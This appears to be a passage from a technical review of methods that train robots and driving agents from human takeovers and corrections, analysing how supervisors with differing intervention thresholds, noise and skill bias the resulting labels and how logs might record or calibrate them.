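MILE infers the scale of its values from the corrections, because the Boltzmann rule ties that scale to how consistently the human acts. Under the rule, with the cart's current values, the human turns gently left 37% of the time and brakes 15% of the time. If every value were ten times as large, the human would turn gently left 88% of the time and almost never brake. The inferred scale would be too small for a supervisor who judges well but steers badly, because clumsy steering would count as evidence that the actions hardly differ in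 value.

Even with that link, Korkmaz and Bıyık had to set the effort cost and the noise by hand for each task, because the log-probabilities vary in scale from task to task. The cost ranged from 3 for the lunar lander to 150 for a button-pressing task, and the noise from 1 to 200 for the same two tasks. A higher cost doesn't necessarily mean a more reluctant supervisor, since its effect depends on the noise. A supervisor who expected no improvement from taking over would still do so 0.1% of the time with the lander and 23% of the time with the button.

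A more realistic model usually allows more explanations for the same takeover. If the supervisor's threshold for stepping in can vary by state, frequent takeovers beside a wall could mean that mistakes there are more serious or that the supervisor tolerates less risk there. Korkmaz and Bıyık attribute takeovers near the glass jar to the larger loss, but a lower threshold near glass would produce the same takeovers. If the supervisor's mental model of the agent is also unknown, the supervisor may have stepped in because they wrongly predicted the agent's next action.

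Takeover rates can still be used to rank actions by their gaps. If the threshold and the noise stay the same within a state, and the supervisor sees what the agent is doing, the action with the higher takeover rate has the larger gap. This requires some noise in the supervisor's decisions. A supervisor who applied the threshold exactly would take over every time the agent went straight or braked, so the log would not show which was worse.

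Anything beyond that order has to come from another source, such as the task reward Teegavarapu and colleagues used or the lateness grades Zhu and colleagues collected. The grades rank the thresholds behind different takeovers but don't show how far apart those thresholds are.

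## Supervisors with different thresholds and the labels they produce

When several people supervise the same agent, their thresholds and noise may differ, so takeover rates may no longer rank its actions correctly. Suppose two supervisors watch the cart for equal amounts of time. They value its actions identically and both have a noise of 0.2, but one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other a stricter threshold of 0.1. The probit model then gives these takeover rates.

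| Action | Value gap | Lenient supervisor (0.5) | Strict supervisor (0.1) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle left | 0 | 0.6% | 31% | 16% |
| Hard left | 0.2 | 7% | 69% | 38% |
| Straight | 0.8 | 93% | 99.98% | 97% |
| Braking | 0.9 | 98% | 99.997% | 99% |

### One threshold for two people

A designer who doesn't know that there were two supervisors might fit a single threshold θ and noise σ to the combined rates for going straight and turning hard left. On the normal curve, 97% and 38% correspond to 1.83 and −0.31, so

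$$\frac{0.8-\theta}{\sigma}=1.83,\qquad \frac{0.2-\theta}{\sigma}=-0.31$$

The solution is a threshold of about 0.29 and a noise level of about 0.28. Neither person has that threshold, and both are more consistent than that noise level suggests.

This error is not visible in the combined takeover rates. The fitted model predicts takeovers for 15% of gentle left turns and 99% of braking, almost exactly what the two supervisors produce together. The error appears only when a method interprets a particular takeover. Under the fitted model, a takeover favours straight over hard left by about 2.5 to 1. The correct figure is 14 to 1 if the lenient supervisor took over and 1.4 to 1 if the strict one did, so the model gives too little weight to the lenient supervisor's takeovers and too much to the strict supervisor's.

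The order of events gives a clue that supervisors have different thresholds. If the cart turns hard left twice while the same supervisor is watching, that supervisor takes over both times in 24% of cases. If every hard left had an independent 38% chance of a takeover, the figure would be 14%. A designer could notice this clustering without knowing the supervisors' names, as long as the log marks where each supervisor's session begins.

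### Two supervisors in two aisles

Suppose the strict supervisor watches only aisle A of a warehouse and the lenient one watches only aisle B. The cart makes a mistake with a gap of 0.3 in aisle A and one with a gap of 0.5 in aisle B. The strict supervisor takes over after the smaller mistake 84% of the time, and the lenient supervisor takes over after the larger one 50% of the time, so the smaller mistake looks worse if we judge by takeover rates.

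Either supervisor alone would have put the two mistakes in the right order. The strict one would take over from them 84% and 98% of the time, and the lenient one 16% and 50%. If both had split their time equally between the aisles, the combined rates would be 50% and 74%, still in the right order. Each supervisor's takeover rate rises with the gap, so their average rises too, provided that every action gets the same mix of supervisors. The order can be wrong when who is watching depends on where the cart is or what it is doing.

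### What the mixture does to each reading

The acceptability bound assumes a single line between good and bad, and here there are two. If both supervisors apply their thresholds exactly, the strict one always objects to a hard left and the lenient one never does. EIL then receives equal numbers of good and bad labels for the same step. If *C* is the cost of a hard left, its average bound loss is

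$$\tfrac12\max(0,\,C-B)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,B-C)=\tfrac12\,|C-B|$$

This is lowest when *C* equals *B*, so training moves the hard left onto the threshold, which matches neither supervisor's judgment. In the aisles, exact thresholds would make EIL label the smaller mistake bad and the larger one good. The cart never compares the two mistakes directly, because EIL chooses between actions in a single state. But a cost function built on shared features, such as distance to the shelves, would extend the strict standard to aisle B and the lenient one to aisle A.

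The takeover penalty works well with the equal mixture at the corner. If nothing after the corner matters, it gives the four actions values of −0.16, −0.38, −0.97 and −0.99, which is the correct order. Including the strict supervisor even helps distinguish the two left turns, whose takeover rates differ by only 6 percentage points under the lenient supervisor but by 22 when the two supervisors are combined.

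Having different supervisors in the two aisles is a more serious problem for the penalty, because value learning compares whole routes. Suppose the cart can take either aisle, each has one decision point, and the cart always picks the best action there. The strict supervisor in aisle A still intervenes 31% of the time, and the lenient one in aisle B 0.6%, so the cart learns to avoid aisle A. Takeovers in aisle B would reach 31% only if the cart made a mistake there with a gap of 0.4.

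A preference depends less on the threshold, because a supervisor's tolerance doesn't change whether a hard left is better than going straight. But the threshold does affect which pairs enter the log. The strict supervisor makes 91% of the takeovers from a hard left, so the policy learns about such fine distinctions almost entirely from one person.

Those fine distinctions also require more skill. If the supervisor takes over while the agent is going straight, either left turn makes the stored preference true, but if they take over from a hard left, only a gentle left does. A strict supervisor who always steers hard left would store a false preference every time they took over from a gentle left. The two aisles don't reverse any preference, since each pair compares two actions in the same state, but more pairs would come from the smaller mistake than from the larger one, so it would influence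 training more.

### Evidence that supervisors differ

To compare supervisors fairly, researchers have to show them the same behaviour. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* did this by having all 27 participants watch recordings of the same four runs of a robot exploring tunnels. They could intervene once per run by choosing a point for the robot to drive to, which stopped the recording. This is less than a full takeover, but it measures when people decide to act.

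The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the 5 experienced operators. Timing differed more between scenarios than between groups. The analysis seems to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four, so it probably overstates how certain the group difference is.

People with intermediate experience waited about as long as the experienced operators before intervening, but they often pointed the robot in the wrong direction. The researchers simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention. It explored significantly more after interventions by the intermediate and experienced groups than it did alone, but not after those by novices. Confidence was a poor guide to when or how well people intervened. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0, experienced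 operators 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2.

The novices may have had the same threshold as the experienced operators and intervened earlier because they expected a worse outcome. The experienced operators knew that the robot often freed itself, so a stalled robot may have looked less serious to them.

Even one person may intervene at different moments when watching the same behaviour again. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of failed robot runs, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Two operators are too few to show much about how people vary in general. Because every video ended in failure, the test measured when the operators would intervene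 but hardly whether they would. After the first viewing, the operators also knew what would happen in each video.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator study in which 43 people repeatedly drove the same 4.5 km of country road with a system that controlled the car's speed. Drivers could override the system with the pedals or change its set speed. An adaptive version learned each driver's preferred speed at each point on the road from that driver's interventions.

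With the adaptive version, the share of driving time under some kind of override fell from 55% to 23%, and 40 of the 43 drivers rated its speeds higher. Part of the fall in override time comes from how the researchers counted, because the adaptive system remembered earlier speed settings and only new ones counted as interventions. Pedal use, which doesn't have this problem, fell from 22% to 12%. The drivers also always used the adaptive version second, when they had more practice.

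These results show that a driver's own takeovers are useful for adjusting the system to that driver. They don't show how much drivers differ, because nobody drove with another person's speeds or with an average of everyone's. If all 43 drivers wanted to accelerate earlier on leaving the village, a single shared adjustment might have worked just as well. Schwager and colleagues also cite earlier recordings from real roads, in which drivers consistently intervened at a few bends but not at similar ones, a pattern that one threshold per driver would not describe.

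### Telling a threshold from other differences

Two supervisors may produce different logs for reasons other than their thresholds. If only the threshold differs, the takeover rates for all actions, converted to z-scores, shift by the same amount. Hard left and straight are at −1.5 and 1.5 for the lenient supervisor, and at 0.5 and 3.5 for the strict one. Both shift by 2, and multiplying this by the noise of 0.2 gives the 0.4 difference between the thresholds. If the shift varied between actions, the supervisors would have to differ in something besides their thresholds, such as noise or values.

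Supervisors with different values can rank the same actions in opposite orders. A supervisor who prefers hard left turns will take over from a gentle left more often than from a hard one, and no threshold produces that pattern if the gentle left is the better action. When supervisors disagree in this way, a designer who combines their logs has to choose whose values the agent should follow.

Differences in skill show up mainly in supervisors' corrections. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, some participants' corrections were helpful more often than others'. But skill can also affect how often supervisors take over. In the model that Luo and colleagues used, supervisors tend not to take over when they would do worse than the agent, so an unskilled supervisor may look like a lenient one.

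Slow reactions delay a takeover but don't necessarily make it less likely. At ten steps a second, someone who needs half a second to react intervenes 5 steps after the mistake, and someone who needs 1.5 seconds intervenes 15 steps after it. A method that penalises the last step before the takeover will therefore penalise different actions for the same mistake. If the cart recovers before the slower person acts, they may not take over at all, and their slow reaction will again look like leniency.

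One supervisor's threshold can also change over time. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.5 halfway through the data, and the cart behaves the same way throughout, the combined rates are the same as those from the strict and lenient supervisors together. Recording dates as well as names would help reveal this drift, which names alone would not show. However, the agent normally improves over the same period, so a falling takeover rate could mean better driving, a more tired supervisor or both. One way to separate these causes is to show the supervisor an old recording again, since the agent's behaviour in it has not changed.

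### Training with inconsistent supervisors

Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice human might cause learning to plateau, as their inconsistent programmed supervisor did in the racing game. But that test had only one supervisor, so it concerns erratic judgement rather than differences between supervisors who each apply a stable standard.

It is also hard to tell how much of the plateau came from inconsistency, because the test did not include a consistent supervisor for the same game. A lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. The learner used the supervisor network's own internal features and needed to learn only the 27 numbers that turn them into scores, so it could have reproduced the supervisor's scores exactly. Poor driving by the supervisor could have been a cause, and Spencer and colleagues name both inconsistency and suboptimality. HG-DAgger also plateaued without using good and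 bad labels, so mistakes in those labels cannot be the whole explanation.

Pronovost and colleagues controlled the errors more precisely. In their lunar lander simulation, they introduced either false stops, which had no cause, or missed stops, where the program should have stopped the lander and did not. The table shows the percentage of successful landings. The error rate for false stops is the chance of at least one in a typical successful run, while the rate for missed stops is the chance of a miss at each step where a stop was due.

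| Error rate | False stops: RIFT | False stops: penalty only | Missed stops: RIFT | Missed stops: penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 66 | 99 | 66 |
| 40% | 97 | 58 | 99 | 58 |
| 80% | 92 | 47 | 99 | 31 |
| 95% | 85 | 38 | 97 | 53 |
| 99% | 61 | 59 | 95 | 20 |

RIFT tolerated both kinds of error well until a false stop was almost certain in every run. The scores for the penalty-only agent have margins of roughly 15 to 25 percentage points, so the changes in them are weak evidence of a real effect. Pronovost and colleagues explain that missed stops do less harm because they shrink the average penalty but still leave bad actions earning less than good ones. If the supervisor misses 80% of the stops that are due, for example, the average penalty shrinks from −1 to −0.2. A false stop also ends the run, so the agent learns nothing about the states that would have followed.

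By the same explanation, this robustness might not extend to the two aisles. The errors in the test were random and equally likely wherever the same conditions held. When different people watch different places, penalties shrink by different amounts from place to place, which can change how the agent ranks its options. RIFT's pull toward its prior policy would offer only limited protection, because at a small weight ω the agent prioritizes avoiding takeovers. Pronovost and colleagues compared strict and lenient programmed supervisors, but each agent learned from only one of them.

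Two runs that begin with similar actions may have different total rewards, because the supervisor takes over early in one and late or never in the other. An ordinary action value averages these outcomes, whereas the GAINS method learns their distribution, which it represents with 25 values from each of two networks. It leaves out the most optimistic estimates during training. When the robot explores, it averages the worst 50% or 70% (depending on the task) of the predicted outcomes for each of several possible actions, and takes the action with the highest average.

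This can make the robot more cautious when takeovers are unpredictable, but it can't correct for differences between supervisors. If only the takeover penalties count in the two aisles, the worst 70% of outcomes average −1 for the small mistake in aisle A and −0.71 for the larger one in aisle B, so the smaller mistake still scores worse. The method doesn't use the supervisor's identity, and Zhang and colleagues state that it does not try to identify how intervention delays are distributed. It deals with the spread in outcomes from all sources, including inconsistent timing.

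In simulation, people decided when to take over and trained programs supplied the corrections. GAINS succeeded in 94% of attempts at pushing boxes to their targets, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 44% improvement over a version of RLIF with the same success reward. When they removed the cautious choice of actions, the success rate fell by 13%. It also fell clearly when they replaced the distribution with a single average. The largest drop they gave a figure for, 31%, came from removing a change that helps the networks learn from large success rewards, a separate problem from inconsistent supervision. The experiments did not compare consistent with inconsistent supervisors, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from handling inconsistency.

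A theoretical result gives an idea of how harmful wrong labels could be in the worst case. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, study agents that learn from human labels which states are irreversible, such as those after a robot has knocked an object off a table. If the agent's estimate of these labels is wrong by at most δ in every state, the value it loses is at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

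*R*<sub>max</sub> and *R*<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest rewards, and ε sets how far below the lowest reward an irreversible state is scored. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, γ is 0.9 and ε is close to 0, so the largest possible total is 10. An error δ of 0.01 could reduce that total by up to 2. At 0.05 the limit on the loss reaches 10, which is the whole total, so it guarantees nothing. Actual losses may be far smaller, but δ is the largest error in any state, so one badly labelled state is enough to make the guarantee useless.

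### Recording who supervised

The easiest remedy is to record who was supervising at each step, including the steps without a takeover. Pathak and Krishna store a user for each correction, though for a different purpose. If one person can trigger a takeover and another can steer, as in *HELP*, the log should include both names, because the takeover depends on the first person's threshold and the correction on the second person's skill. The names make it possible to estimate how the supervisors differ, though they don't correct any labels by themselves.

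With names in the log, a designer can give each supervisor *i* a separate threshold:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a,i)=\Phi\left(\frac{\text{gap}(s,a)-\theta_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The gaps are the same for everyone, so this model assumes that the supervisors share the same values. As with a single supervisor, takeovers alone don't determine the units, so the designer learns only how far apart the thresholds are relative to the noise.

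The amount of data needed to estimate a supervisor's threshold depends on what the agent does. If the gaps and the noise are already known, estimating the strict supervisor's threshold with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 28 hard left turns. Going straight would take almost 4,900 trials, because the strict supervisor nearly always takes over, and a slightly different threshold would hardly change that. For the lenient supervisor, either action takes about 60 trials, and an action with a gap of exactly 0.5 would take 25. Borderline actions are therefore the most informative, and an agent takes fewer of them as it improves.

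Spencer and colleagues suggest treating learning from several experts as a set of related tasks, but leave this to future work. The experiments with RIFT and GAINS did not estimate a threshold for each supervisor either.

### Comparing only within one supervisor

A designer can avoid estimating thresholds by comparing a supervisor's takeovers only with that same person's other decisions. The driving system of Schwager and colleagues is a tested example of keeping people apart in this way, although it learns speeds directly instead of ranking actions. For each pedal intervention, it assumes that the driver reacted late, so it stretches the intervention backwards along the road:

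$$d_i' = d_i-0.5\,(d_n-d_i)$$

Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is a position during the intervention and *d*<sub>n</sub> is the position where it ended. If the driver pressed the accelerator from 100 to 140 metres, the adjusted intervention begins at 80 metres. The system limits this shift to the distance the car covers in three seconds and reduces it near sharp bends. It then averages the driver's speed with its own, on the assumption that drivers overreact. If the system was driving at 70 km/h and the driver sped up to 80, the new speed is 75 before smoothing.

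One drive of about three and a half minutes gave the system enough data to reduce interventions significantly, and it updated again after each further drive. But it also learned from accidental interventions, and the affected drivers found the effects hard to undo. Schwager and colleagues recommend sorting interventions by cause and learning only from those that a driver repeats over several drives, which would require more data.

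A private car can keep a separate speed profile for each driver. This is harder for a delivery cart that several people supervise at different times, because the cart needs a single way to behave. Comparing each supervisor's decisions only with their own also gives no way to rank the two aisles, since neither person watched both. To rank them, the supervisors would need to swap aisles for part of the time. It is an open question how much a method must learn afresh for each person, but the Yale study's test on unseen participants suggests that some of what it learns from one group applies to others.

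### Shared calibration clips

Supervisors can also judge the same set of recordings before they start supervising and again from time to time, so that differences between their answers cannot come from differences in what the agent did. The tunnel study and the video test by Zhang and colleagues both used recordings to measure how people's timing differs, but neither used the measurements to correct a robot's training labels.

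If the situation in a clip gets steadily worse, a designer could find the supervisor's stopping point with few questions. Xie and colleagues use a binary search to label irreversible states. They ask about a state in the middle of a run and, depending on the answer, discard the half before or after it. This works because every state that follows an irreversible one is also irreversible. A run of 1,000 steps takes about 10 questions. The same search would work for a takeover threshold if the supervisor answered consistently, but the video test suggests that each clip would need several repetitions.

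A person watching a clip has been asked to pay attention, and a slow response does no harm. They may be stricter or more patient during a real shift, and repeating the clips doesn't remove this limitation. The clips also have to include borderline behaviour, since nearly everyone would object to a cart that drives into a wall.

### Estimating each supervisor's error rates

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable observers are when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each observer departs from those answers, uses these error rates to weight the observers' judgements, and revises the answers. It repeats these steps until the results stabilize.

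Applied to takeovers, the method would estimate how often each supervisor takes over from acceptable and from unacceptable actions. Suppose the lenient and strict supervisors independently judge a recording of an action that is either as bad as going straight or as harmless as a hard left. If both take over, the evidence favours the bad action by about 20 to 1. If only the strict one does, the evidence favours the harmless action by almost 10 to 1, whereas a majority vote would be tied.

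The method needs at least three supervisors to judge the same cases, and their mistakes must be independent. Yes or no answers from two people give three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns: two error rates for each person and the share of unacceptable actions. Three people give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. Ordinary takeover logs don't contain enough shared judgments, because only one person can take over during a real run, and the others then never see what the agent would have done. The supervisors would have to judge recordings, or watch together and each press a button that doesn't affect the agent.

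The method also treats every disagreement as somebody's error. It would count the strict supervisor's takeovers from hard left turns as false alarms, although that supervisor is correctly applying a different standard. Giving each supervisor a separate threshold describes this better, because two people can then agree on which action is worse but disagree about what to tolerate.
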